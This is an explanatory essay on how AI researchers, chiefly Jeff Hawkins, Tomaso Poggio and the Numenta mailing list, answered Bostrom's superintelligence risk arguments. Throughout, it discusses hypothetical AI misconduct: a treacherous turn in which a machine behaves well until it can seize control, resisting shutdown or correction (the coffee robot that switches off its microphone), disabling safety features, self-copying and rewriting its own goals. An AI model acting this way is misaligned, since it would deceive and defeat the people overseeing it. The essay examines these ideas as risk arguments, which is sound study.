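# How brain-inspired, deep-learning and cognitive-architecture researchers received the superintelligence risk arguments, 2014 to 2017 and after

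## The risk arguments and the three groups that had to answer them

Superintelligence is a machine mind that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He argued that such a machine would pose an existential risk unless its builders first solved some hard problems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future. A few mathematicians, futurists and members of internet mailing lists had discussed versions of this claim for decades. After the book, the claim became a matter of public debate, and the people trying to build intelligent machines had to answer it.

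The three groups of researchers disagreed about what intelligence was. Brain-inspired researchers hoped to copy the working principles of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. Deep-learning researchers trained large networks of simple, neuron-like units on data. Cognitive-architecture researchers designed whole minds, combining memory, reasoning, learning and goals in one system. Members of all three groups replied to the risk arguments between 2014 and 2017, and some later changed their minds.

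### Bostrom's argument

The core of the book fits into six steps.

1. Machines can in principle reach human-level intelligence, and may do so this century.
2. A machine at about that level may improve itself so fast that it soon leaves human ability far behind. This feedback loop is the intelligence explosion.
3. Its goals need not be ours, because almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
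4. Most goals would give it reason to keep itself running and to gather resources (instrumental convergence).
5. A goal that sounds harmless can have a ruinous fulfilment, one that matches the wording and that its authors would reject (perverse instantiation).
6. A machine with a large enough lead could carry out its plan against human resistance.

Summaries often leave out the last step of the argument. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an argument map on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, rightly makes it a separate premise. The claims about goals explain only why a machine might do harm, and a weak machine with a bad goal could do little.

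In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) supported the first step with physical comparisons. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times. Nerve signals travel at 100 metres a second at most, and a brain has to fit inside a skull. He concluded that the physical limits on machines are far higher than those on brains. He put no firm date on human-level AI, and he granted that the cortex still had "algorithmic tricks" that nobody could reproduce.

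The second step rests on a simple formula that Brundage (2015) singles out for scrutiny in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book. The formula is dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it and R is the difficulty of improving it. While human engineers do the work, O stays roughly level. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system does most of the work itself, so O rises with I. If O = cI and R is constant, dI/dt = (c/R)I and growth is exponential. But if O is still cI and difficulty rises faster than intelligence, say R = kI², then dI/dt = c/(kI), and progress slows with every gain even though the machine is doing its own research.

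The formula does not determine which case holds. Brundage also cites two doubts. The economist Robin Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that extra spending on a technology speeds up its progress.

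The two theses about goals come from an earlier paper. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence narrowly, as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". On that definition, a brilliant planner could devote itself to counting grains of sand. The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which ones real engineers are likely to produce, and Ben Goertzel, a builder of cognitive architectures, later criticized this limitation. Bostrom's one claim about likelihood was that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than a human-like set of values.

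According to the instrumental convergence thesis, whatever a machine's final goal, it is more likely to reach that goal if it still exists, keeps the same goal, thinks better, and has better technology and more resources. This applies even if the machine does not value its own survival. It also applies to modest goals. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paper clips can always use more resources to check its count, and Bostrom argues that it would keep checking as long as no other action served its goal better. He adds that an agent's reasons for pursuing these advantages become harder to predict when several powerful agents compete. His thesis covers "many intelligent agents", a weaker claim than the Karlsruhe map's "all superintelligent systems".

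### A machine told to make people smile

In his TED talk, Bostrom described a machine programmed with the goal of making people smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it finds that it can meet the goal more effectively by taking control of the world and putting electrodes into people's facial muscles. In the book, the machine paralyses those muscles into a permanent beaming smile, according to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

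To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose the machine is a utility maximiser, an agent that scores possible outcomes with a fixed function and picks the action with the highest expected score. Its score is the hours of smiling per person per day. Jokes reliably yield one hour. The electrodes would yield 24, but if the attempt fails, people shut the machine down and the score is zero. If the attempt has a chance p of success, its expected score is 24p, which exceeds the score for jokes once p passes 1/24, or about 4 per cent. The machine therefore tells jokes when the chance of success is 1 per cent but, with the same goal, uses the electrodes when the chance is 10 per cent.

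The machine may know that its programmers meant happiness, and that knowledge helps it predict their resistance, but its score counts only smiles. It also has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it would then produce fewer smiles. It behaves well while it is still telling jokes, which is why Bostrom thought testing would give false comfort. He called the later change in behaviour a treacherous turn, and wrote that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." In the version in *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and earns money until it can wire up the sponsor's pleasure centres.

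Bostrom called the electrodes a cartoon example and did not expect things to go wrong in that way. He wanted a machine that would use its intelligence to learn what people value and be motivated to act on what it learned, rather than one with a longer list of instructions. The example depends on a design in which the goal is stored in one place and nothing the machine learns can change it. Cortical theorists and architecture builders had views on whether a very intelligent machine would have that design, since this is a question about how minds work.

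### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, which could then design better ones still. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, and that it would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

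Good, who named the intelligence explosion, expected the machine to resemble a brain and to learn. It would have "vast artificial neural circuitry" along lines suggested by the psychologist Donald Hebb, who held that brain cells that fire together come to form assemblies. It would learn from reward and punishment, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child. Good had made an even earlier version of the argument in a 1959 paper on perceptrons, the first trainable neural networks. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline on the forum LessWrong (lukeprog, 2012), quotes that paper on an explosion that could end in utopia or in extermination, and on the importance of giving machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 Good was arguing that an off switch would not be enough, since the machine could influence who its operators were.

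From 1991 much of the discussion moved to the Extropians' mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life. Bostrom joined in 1996, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015). lukeprog names Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky among those who later developed the list's ideas in public. Bostrom and Goertzel, one of his main critics among the architecture builders, thus drew on the same conversation.

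The physicist and computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the part about motives its first systematic form. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) described drives toward self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources, and defined a drive as a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper appeared in the proceedings, co-edited by Goertzel, of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to learn and do the range of mental tasks that people can. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is the transcript of his presentation in Memphis in March 2008 to people who were trying to build such a machine. He warned them that even a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, because it could not win games while switched off. He said this was true whether the system ran on neural nets, production systems (sets of if-then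 rules) or theorem provers.

He reached that conclusion through economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste money. He argued that a self-improving machine would look for such flaws in itself and remove them. By a theorem of decision theory, it would in the limit behave as if it maximised a utility function. Bostrom accepted the conclusion about resources and survival but made this step less strict. An agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies has little reason to remove them all. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger, and he meant something closer to a person's reason for filing a tax return.

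Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, helped to found the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's intelligence explosion and say the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from it. The smile example comes from an argument between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to value human happiness by recognising it in faces and voices. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might settle for tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. The dispute was also partly about how machines learn, since Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for learning from rewards, with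 one particular kind of neural network.

### How the argument reached the public

In the summer of 2014, Bostrom told Miles that "maybe six people" were working full time on the control of superintelligence. The interview, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, also covers the spread of deep learning from Google to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter. The main public events came within about eight months.

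- July 2014: the book appeared in Britain, and in September in the United States, as Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reported.
- August 2014: Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".
- December 2014: the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.
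- January 2015: researchers signed an open letter on making AI beneficial, and Musk gave $10 million for safety research. On 28 January Forbes and The Fiscal Times reported that Bill Gates was worried as well, according to the references in Wikipedia's article *Superintelligence*.
- March 2015: Gates, at a forum in China, asked of those who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

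Many of the people Gates had in mind worked in AI. Khatchadourian found prominent researchers who thought Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction, among them Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". The dispute took place largely in blogs and newspapers rather than peer-reviewed journals, so each side mostly saw caricatures of the other's views. Brundage complained that op-eds kept rebutting Bostrom's book by listing the failings of current AI. Bostrom argued that keeping highly intelligent systems safe is hard enough to deserve serious research now, even if such systems are decades or more away.

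### Three ideas of intelligence

Jeff Hawkins started from biology. He had founded Palm, which made handheld computers, and then Numenta in 2005. He thought that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns a model of the world and uses it to predict what comes next, while an older part of the brain supplies drives and emotions. Numenta's theory and software, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), imitated how the neocortex learns sequences. Outside developers argued with company staff on the public mailing list for NuPIC, the open-source version of the software. Tomaso Poggio, who directed a centre for the study of brains and machines at MIT, came to similar questions through research on vision. Both men reached a wider public through essays and talks.

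Someone who shares Hawkins's view of the brain can accept that machines will outthink people and still see no threat, because a machine neocortex without the old brain would have a model of the world but no goals. Omohundro's argument does not address that position directly, because it starts with a system that already acts to reach a goal. The two sides disagree about whether anyone would build useful intelligence without goals.

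Deep learning is the current form of connectionism, the approach that explains or builds intelligence with networks of simple units that learn. Its leading figures in 2014 included Geoffrey Hinton at Google, Yann LeCun at Facebook, Andrew Ng at Baidu and Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal. They trained networks with an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce a measured error. They knew from experience how narrow their systems were and how much data they needed, which encouraged doubt about the first two steps of Bostrom's argument. Yet their method gives every system an explicit quantity to optimise, which perverse instantiation requires. They gave their views at conferences, in interviews and on social media. Doubt based on the weakness of present systems can fade as the systems improve, but a belief that intelligence comes without drives does not depend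 on the latest results.

Researchers who worked on cognitive architectures, including Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project, and Richard Loosemore, could not call AGI remote, because they were trying to build it. They met at the AGI conferences and argued on an AGI mailing list. Their designs tended to spread motivation across many interacting processes. To someone working on such a design, the machine with one fixed scoring function looks odd, and they might naturally ask why a very intelligent system should take that form.

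A researcher's theory of intelligence was only one influence on how they answered the risk arguments. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to use neural circuitry and still worried about it. Researchers also had employers, grants and their field's reputation to protect. The groups overlapped too, since HTM, a brain-inspired model, is a network of neuron-like units, as deep-learning systems are. Theory is most likely to have shaped an answer when the researcher's stated reason relies on it, as when someone argues that a machine would not seek to survive because the survival drive belongs to the old brain.

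### What each kind of source can reveal

An essay is the best place to find a complete argument because it gives the author's reasons in the order the author chose. But it is also public, and the author often has a company or a field to defend. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a page for donors by the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommends an Edge.org discussion of Bostrom's book as "broadly representative" of the objections its staff had met. This description is useful evidence about the range of arguments, but it does not show how many researchers held each one.

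Mailing-list posts are quicker and less guarded. They are dated, and because other members reply, they show what a person falls back on when challenged. But a handful of people write most of the messages, and a silent subscriber may agree, disagree or not have read the thread. Archives also have gaps. For example, lukeprog could not publish the early years of the Extropians' list because its subscribers had agreed to keep them private.

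Journalists choose the questions in an interview, and editors choose which quotes to keep. A researcher who dismisses killer robots has not answered the argument about instrumental convergence. Interviews are most informative when the same person answers similar questions over several years, because readers can see whether that person's views changed.

Only surveys can estimate how common a view was, and their results depend on who replied and what they were asked. In his TED talk, Bostrom described a survey in which AI experts estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do almost any job at least as well as an adult human. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group of experts. These answers don't show whether the experts thought such machines would be dangerous.

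Papers are the easiest sources to test for consistency because researchers have to define their terms in them. Experiments on later AI systems can show whether machines behave as Bostrom or his critics predicted, but not what anyone believed in 2014.

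## Essays and talks by cortical theorists: Jeff Hawkins and Tomaso Poggio

In early December 2014, Jeff Hawkins told a Silicon Valley conference that Numenta would work out how the neocortex produces intelligence. "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe," he said. He added that a lot of smart people considered the work dangerous and that they were wrong. Hawkins expected the hardest scientific question to be answered within the decade, so he couldn't dismiss the danger, as other researchers could, on the grounds that human-level machines were far away. He needed a reason why the machines would be safe once somebody could build them.

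Over the years, Hawkins gave three reasons not to fear a takeover by machines. He argued that things are dangerous because they can copy themselves, not because they are intelligent; that a machine neocortex would lack the old brain's drives; and that a machine has to learn about the world, which takes too long for an intelligence explosion. In March 2015, he and his Numenta co-founder, Donna Dubinsky, published the essay "The Terminator Is Not Coming. The Future Will Thank Us" on the technology site Recode. They also argued against fearing a takeover in a 2016 Recode podcast, *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta*.

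### The five-year forecast

Reporters understood the line about five years in two ways. 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014) presented it as a promise of computers that think and reason on their own. But in the longer quotation on the same page, Hawkins talks about understanding the principles of the neocortex, which engineers could then modify. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who also spoke at the event, took the line in this narrower sense in his blog post about it, *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*. On that reading, Hawkins promised an explanation of the neocortex by the end of 2019 and thinking machines some time afterwards. Gospel Herald's *Palm Computing and Numenta Founder Jeff Hawkins Says True Machine Intelligence Now* gives the wider reading, but much of its wording matches 33rd Square's, so the two are not independent reports.

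The date moved later on either reading. In June 2016 Hawkins gave a talk at Berkeley, which the university posted online as *Jeff Hawkins* (2016). He asked his colleagues what they should be aiming for in 30 or 100 years, though he said it might take only five. In a 2017 article for IEEE Spectrum, he expected brain research and AI to grow together over the next 20 years. Numenta announced the article in *Jeff's new article in IEEE Spectrum*, and Tech in Japan published a translation as *What smart machines should learn from the neocortex*. According to a review by the writer Calum Chace, by 2021 Hawkins had a framework for the neocortex's learning algorithm, with many details still missing, and expected AGI in two or three decades.

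These forecasts cover slightly different things, but the goal did not get nearer as the years passed. Missing a date does not make the machines more dangerous, though it does weaken one reassurance that Hawkins gave Fareed Zakaria on CNN (2015), because that was also a forecast. Six months after his forecast about the neocortex, Hawkins said there was no threat in the foreseeable future, and that people might have something to think about in 30 years, or perhaps in 50 or 100.

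### Copying as the real danger

According to the EE Times summary that Jurvetson quotes, Hawkins told his audience in 2014 that AI is not inherently dangerous, but the ability to self-replicate is. He was "far more worried about people in some lab making a new virus". 33rd Square paraphrased this as a worry about computer viruses, but a new virus from a lab sounds more like biology, and a biological virus illustrates his point better. It has no intelligence, yet it can kill millions of people because each copy makes more copies. A machine that cannot reproduce stays where its owners put it, however intelligent it is. According to a Siemens blog, Hawkins has also said that intelligent machines do not evolve on their own and will not be able to self-replicate.

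The comparison works less well for software. Nobody can copy a brain, but a machine neocortex that runs on ordinary computers is a set of files, which anyone with access can copy with a few commands. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s without any intelligence. A clever program with network access would also be able to copy itself, which is the ability Hawkins fears, unless its owners managed to block it.

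The program might also have a reason to copy itself. If its goal is to keep a factory running, it is more likely to succeed if a second copy is ready to take over. This is the instrumental convergence thesis applied to copying, and it does not require anyone to build in a wish to reproduce. Hawkins could answer that the program would have no drive to keep the factory running, but then his argument about copying depends on his argument about drives.

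### A neocortex without an old brain

Zakaria suggested on CNN that people imagine machines with a human desire for control and domination. Hawkins agreed, and thought those people were mistaken. He granted that recreating humans might be a threat, if anyone could do it, but said that machine intelligence had a different aim.

He did not discuss the anatomy in the interview, but he described it in detail at Berkeley a year later. A reptile has a spinal cord for reflexes, a brain stem for functions such as blood pressure, and further structures for basic emotions and behaviours. These allow an alligator to eat, mate, fight over territory and rear its young. Mammals kept all these structures and added the neocortex, which makes up about 75 per cent of the human brain by volume. The neocortex learns a model of how the world behaves when the animal acts on it. If hunger, fear and ambition come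 from the older structures, an engineer who copies only the neocortex leaves out those drives.

The IEEE Spectrum article covers the same anatomy but contains no argument about danger. In it, Hawkins worries that AI researchers are not ambitious enough. He thinks humanity's survival might depend on intelligent machines, for instance to settle other planets.

Hawkins set out the argument about drives at length in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), which has one chapter on the existential risks of machine intelligence and another on those of human intelligence. He compared the neocortex to a map, which people can use for good or bad purposes but which has no wish to go anywhere. He argued that designers would have to go out of their way to give a machine motives. He would therefore unplug even a conscious machine without concern, because machines "will not care at all if they are shut down" unless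 people deliberately add fears and emotions. Chace, who quotes the passage, found him surprisingly complacent.

The podcaster Sam Harris pressed Hawkins on the subject in a conversation that the newsletter Data Doodle describes in *Nothing to worry about in AGI*. Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand what was happening inside them, which left countless ways to create danger by accident. Hawkins accepted that there was a risk but denied that it was existential, and said that people who feared an existential threat "don't understand what intelligence is". He argued that engineers could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, but they don't. He also told Harris that he thought about the danger a lot, because "I don't want to do something stupid." The newsletter's author was not much comforted by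 an argument that relied on engineers' good habits, which can change.

Hawkins has a strong case against the fear of a machine that hates people or wants to rule them, and Yann LeCun made a similar point about drives. But Bostrom had not predicted such a machine. His orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, which puts him closer to Hawkins than readers of either might expect. Bostrom's smile-making machine needs no fear of death to resist being switched off, only a goal and a model of the world good enough to predict what would happen if it were. Hawkins intends to build machines that have such a model but no goal.

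### How fast a machine could learn

On CNN, Hawkins's main argument against a runaway intelligence explosion was that learning takes time: "This is nonsense. Brains take a long time to train." He said people are born with a raw capability, spend many years at school, and become intelligent about the things they have trained on. He thought machines would be the same, so none would suddenly turn into an oracle. He extended the argument in his book *A Thousand Brains*. According to a reader's critical notes, he argues there that even a machine with a superb learning algorithm has to gather its knowledge by watching natural processes or by building experiments and observatories.

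His 2017 article makes this harder to defend. He imagined machines that work at the scale of molecules and can think and act a million times faster than a person. He wrote that a machine needs no physical body to learn by moving, because it can move through the web by following links and opening files. At Berkeley he had said that a human child takes about 18 years to mature. A machine that could get all the equivalent experience a million times faster would mature in about nine and a half minutes.

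Much of what a machine needs to know may not be available at that speed, however. Suppose a share f of its training has to wait for events in the physical world, and it gets through the rest s times faster than a person. If a person needs T years, the machine needs

T × (f + (1 − f)/s).

With T at 18 years, f at 10 per cent and s at a million, learning takes about 1.8 years, and faster hardware barely shortens it. With f at 1 per cent, it takes a little over two months. These shares are invented, but the formula shows that Hawkins's argument can establish that the physical world sets a minimum time for learning. It can't establish how long that minimum is, because nobody has measured the share it depends on.

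Unlike schoolchildren, many machines can also gather experience at once and pool it, and their owners can copy what one machine has learned, whereas every new human brain has to be trained from the beginning. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are good at designing machines, and much of that work is writing and testing programs, which involves far less waiting than biology or astronomy.

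Hawkins therefore gives a good reason to doubt that a machine will master every field overnight. This bears on the second step of Bostrom's argument, which is about speed. If a machine took ten years to become far more capable than people, people would have longer to notice a problem, but the machine's goals could be just as bad.

### Asking a machine to stop

In August 2020, at a recorded Numenta research meeting, Hawkins commented on *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Hawkins found this hard to believe. He asked why, if he gave a machine one objective and later told it to stop, "would it ignore the new objective"? He said he might pursue something aggressively himself, but would say OK if somebody asked him not to.

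Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, partly agreed with Hawkins in a reply on the Numenta forum. Hawkins had understood Russell to claim that a machine will always find a way to prevent people from stopping it, and Byrnes thought that claim was much too strong. He argued that a machine whose objective is to do whatever its overseer wants would plausibly respect an off switch, and that one that cannot plan far ahead, or is not aware of itself, would be unlikely to seize control of the switch.

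But Byrnes thought Hawkins was considering the wrong moment. A machine will follow a new objective once programmers have installed it, but it may resist the change while the old objective still governs its choices. Suppose a robot wants only to fetch coffee and sees its owner coming to change the order to tea. Listening would make it stop wanting coffee, so it would fetch none. By its current objective, the better plan is to switch off its microphone and fetch the coffee. Byrnes compared such a machine to a novelist halfway through a masterpiece, who would refuse brain surgery that removed the desire to write as firmly as they would refuse to die.

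Hawkins returned to the subject in *A Thousand Brains*, where he argued that the danger depends on two improbable conditions. The machine would have to accept a first request and ignore all later ones, and it would have to control enough of the world's communications, production and transport to defeat every attempt to stop it. Bostrom's argument also needs something like the second condition, and Hawkins is right to treat it separately. The first condition repeats the question he asked in 2020 and has the same weakness, since a machine can understand a later request and still see it as an obstacle.

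He also expected engineers to build in safety features, as they did in his own car, which brakes for an obstacle even when he is pressing the accelerator. The comparison leaves out the possibility that an AI system would look for ways to disable its safety features.

### Which goals should a machine neocortex have?

Byrnes's main objection starts from Hawkins's own theory. Byrnes accepts that the neocortex runs a general learning algorithm and that motives come from elsewhere in the brain, then asks what a machine neocortex would do without those motives.

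Such a machine, placed in a forest with sensors and a robot body, could spend its time building better models of insects, clouds, dirt or the way light scatters, or it could ignore the forest and do mathematics. Any of these would improve its model of the world, so the aim of having a good model does not settle which to pursue. Something has to direct its attention to what its owners want it to understand. Byrnes thinks this would take software versions of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions, and perhaps of the midbrain. Bender had made a related point on Numenta's mailing list in *Response to Jeff Hawkins interview* (2015), writing that an isolated cortex "can cause nothing".

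Hawkins's neuroscience gives Byrnes some support. At Berkeley, Hawkins said that every known region of the neocortex has cells that send signals out of it and generate movement. Even V1, the first region to process visual input, influences where the eyes turn next. An organ wired this way produces behaviour, unlike a map, and something must determine which behaviour it produces. Hawkins's plans for the machines also give Byrnes some support. In 2017 he wanted them to fly spacecraft, construct buildings and extract resources in places where people could not survive, and a construction robot is of little use unless it works toward a finished building.

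In his book, Hawkins imagines a conversation between the two parts of an animal's brain to show how they cooperate. The old brain is hungry, and the neocortex calmly reports two places where there was food before, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The word "tiger" frightens the old brain, which rejects the second plan. Byrnes turns this conversation into a design for a machine in which a neocortex proposes plans and a second component, the judge, approves or rejects them.

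He then tries to specify the judge for a robot that has to build a colony on Mars. The colony needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant, and the robot has run out of lubricant. The judge has to approve ideas for finding more. If it understands the world well enough to know why lubricant matters, it is itself an intelligent machine that needs goals, and the designers face the original problem again. If it is a simple program, it has to score patterns of activity whose meaning it does not understand, and its scores may match only roughly what the designers want. Designers can use Hawkins's division of the brain to decide where to put the goals, but it does not help them choose the goals or write them in code.

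Byrnes described two ways a machine of this kind might end up with a single overriding goal. Programmers might give it one on purpose, because progress toward a goal such as earning money or finding a better solar cell is easy to measure. Up to a point, a machine that pursues nothing else is probably the best tool for the job, so a cautious team would have to accept worse results than a careless one. Alternatively, a machine that could edit its own connections might delete whatever conflicted with its strongest goal at the time. Byrnes gave the example that when he reads about the crates in which farmers confine pregnant pigs, he resolves to stop eating pork, but the resolve fades. If he could edit his own neocortex, he might make it permanent.

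One forum member objected that a truly intelligent system has a broad model of the world, and would therefore have many temporary goals rather than one. Byrnes answered that a broad model is useful for almost any goal. His example, a friendly dig at Hawkins, was that someone whose only ambition was to understand the brain and build intelligent machines would still have reason to learn about venture capital, management and nutrition.

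Byrnes's reply succeeds against the claim that leaving out the old brain makes a machine safe, as long as the machine has to act. It is weaker for a machine that only makes predictions. Numenta's product Grok looked for unusual patterns in data from computer servers, and a far more intelligent version might not need a goal any more than Grok did. Byrnes doubts that a pure predictor could do the hardest intellectual work, because a thinker has to decide which lines of thought to pursue, and those decisions need some measure of success. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about how thinking works, much like Hawkins's own. There may also be a middle way between a judge that is too clever and one that is too simple, such as a trained network that learns to recognise good plans without having goals of its own. Byrnes has said he is open to that.

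The reply also doesn't show that disaster is likely. Byrnes considers a single-minded machine possible but not inevitable, and he thinks researchers may find a way to install safe goals. He wants scientists to learn how the older brain structures steer the neocortex before anyone finishes building an artificial neocortex, just as Enrico Fermi worked out how to control a nuclear reactor before he built the first one. If Hawkins is right that the neocortex's algorithm is within reach, this proposal becomes more urgent.

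Hawkins held to his view after the release of ChatGPT. Sima interviewed him for the Chinese outlet Jiemian News and used his conclusion as the headline, *AI will not destroy humanity*. In *AI Isn’t Intelligent*, an episode of the podcast Life With Machines, Hawkins dismissed deep learning, the approach large AI companies have taken, as fancy pattern matching and predicted that AI built on the brain's principles would eventually surpass human intelligence.

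### Poggio: many problems, many Nobel prizes

Tomaso Poggio published *Is Research in Intelligence an Existential Risk?* (2014) within two weeks of Hawkins's talk that year. He wrote as director of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, which is based at MIT and funded by the US National Science Foundation, and said he was arguing on behalf of his collaborators and many colleagues. Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings had been in the news, and Poggio wanted to change the terms of the debate.

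He began with the benefits, arguing that progress on intelligence would give people better tools for thinking and so speed up progress on every other scientific problem. He also expected gains in education, mental health and collective decisions. He concluded that society should greatly expand the research rather than withdraw from it. He directs a centre that depends on public money, so he has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but his argument about risk does not depend on it.

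Poggio thought nobody could define "intelligence" precisely. He asked whether ENIAC, an early electronic computer, was intelligent because it calculated much faster than people, and he asked the same about a fly that manoeuvres better than any human pilot and about a colony of ants. In the early twentieth century, writers in popular science journals discussed "the problem of life" as if biologists might one day find a single substance that explained it. Biology turned out to be many problems, and Poggio believed the same of human intelligence, which he called "not one but many Nobel prizes". His centre had drawn up a list of separate questions about abilities such as recognising objects, identifying faces, gauging emotions and using language. He thought a single genius was highly unlikely to solve them all at once, so he saw little reason to fear the sudden appearance of a superhuman, hostile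 AI like the one in the film *Transcendence*.

Hawkins and Poggio were both reassuring, but their reasons conflict, so a reader could not fully accept both. Hawkins believed that one algorithm, repeated across the neocortex, produces vision, language, engineering and everything else people count as intelligence, and that his company had nearly found it. If he was right, one discovery could bring many abilities at once. Poggio thought this very unlikely, and his view implies that no single discovery would be enough to produce intelligence, as Hawkins had promised.

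Even on Poggio's assumptions, the breakthroughs do not have to coincide. If five independent problems each have a 10 per cent chance of being solved in any year that they remain open, the chance that researchers solve all five in the first year is 1 in 100,000. But solutions accumulate, and the chance that researchers have solved all five within 20 years is about 52 per cent. Poggio's argument does support the view that the world would see powerful partial results before the whole set was complete. That is a reason to expect some warning, although the last missing piece could still make a large difference.

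Under the heading "Not afraid but watchful", he wrote that coming technologies would be many and powerful, and therefore potentially dangerous in their use and misuse, like all technologies. His essay answers the fear of a sudden takeover, but it does not discuss Bostrom's claims about goals or whether a machine's goals might conflict with its makers'.

In October 2014 Poggio said that describing the content of an image, one of the problems he treated as separate, would be among the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine and would take another cycle of basic research, lasting about twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Khatchadourian, who reports this in the New Yorker profile of Bostrom, asked Poggio about the system. Poggio replied that it made automatic associations between objects and words and did not understand what it saw. He added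 that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he had been wrong, and he wondered how anyone could decide.

In his essay, published a month after Google's announcement, Poggio requires a model of an ability to match both human behaviour and the workings of the human brain. The captioning system was not designed to match the brain, so by that standard his forecast could still be right. The standard suits a scientist who wants to explain the mind, but it is a poor guide to when machines will gain an ability or how dangerous they might then be. Google's engineers had joined a network that recognises images to one that produces sentences, two abilities that Poggio lists separately, without needing to explain how the brain does either.

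## What Numenta's developers and AGI researchers wrote on their mailing lists

On 25 May 2015 David Ray, a software architect, sent the NuPIC mailing list a link to a Facebook discussion of Hawkins's CNN interview and asked for comments. Members argued about the danger of superintelligence for the rest of the day. On 30 June one of them reopened the thread to ask whether HTM worked at all. Most participants used or extended Numenta's software but worked elsewhere, and they did not simply repeat what Hawkins, the company's founder, had said. In the main chain of replies from May, nobody used his argument that a machine without an old brain has no drives.

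### Speed and indifference

Matthew Lohbihler thought Hawkins had underplayed how fast a machine could learn. He granted that only so many real experiments can be done in a given time, but said that people already use simulations to get around part of this limit. Simulating protein folding, he said, speeds up drug discovery by many orders of magnitude. A detailed enough simulation leaves fewer possibilities to check in the real world, and he thought discoveries might eventually come faster than people noticed them. He concluded that an intelligence explosion was not a remote possibility.

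Lohbihler's objection shows that Hawkins's minimum learning time can shrink, by amounts that vary from one subject to another. The share of learning that has to wait for physical events sets that minimum, and simulation reduces the share. But a simulation only works out the consequences of rules that somebody already knows. It can replace many experiments on molecules, whose physics is well understood, and far fewer in medicine, where researchers often run a trial because they don't know the rules.

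Lohbihler's main worry, which he took from Yudkowsky, was that a machine might be indifferent to people without being evil. He wrote that nobody yet built AI to care about people because nobody knew how. He asked what would happen if a machine made self-replicating nanobots just to prove a hypothesis. The example is awkward for Hawkins, who wanted machines that learn how the world works but feared things that copy themselves. A machine with only curiosity and the means to run experiments could make such things while learning how the world works. Hawkins could answer that people would choose the experiments, but then safety would depend on supervision as well as on leaving out the old brain.

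Lohbihler also disagreed with Bostrom. He complained that *Superintelligence* describes machines that have every cognitive skill yet fail to understand that people might not want their pleasure centres stimulated forever. Richard Loosemore had based a paper on a similar objection.

### Would a machine value people?

Fergal Byrne, who was writing his own version of HTM, first drew on the Culture science fiction novels, in which artificial minds fight off self-replicating swarms because life is more interesting with everyone else in it. After Lohbihler's message, he developed this into an argument that a machine could only come to improve itself if it appreciated intelligence, so it would not want to destroy other sources of intelligence.

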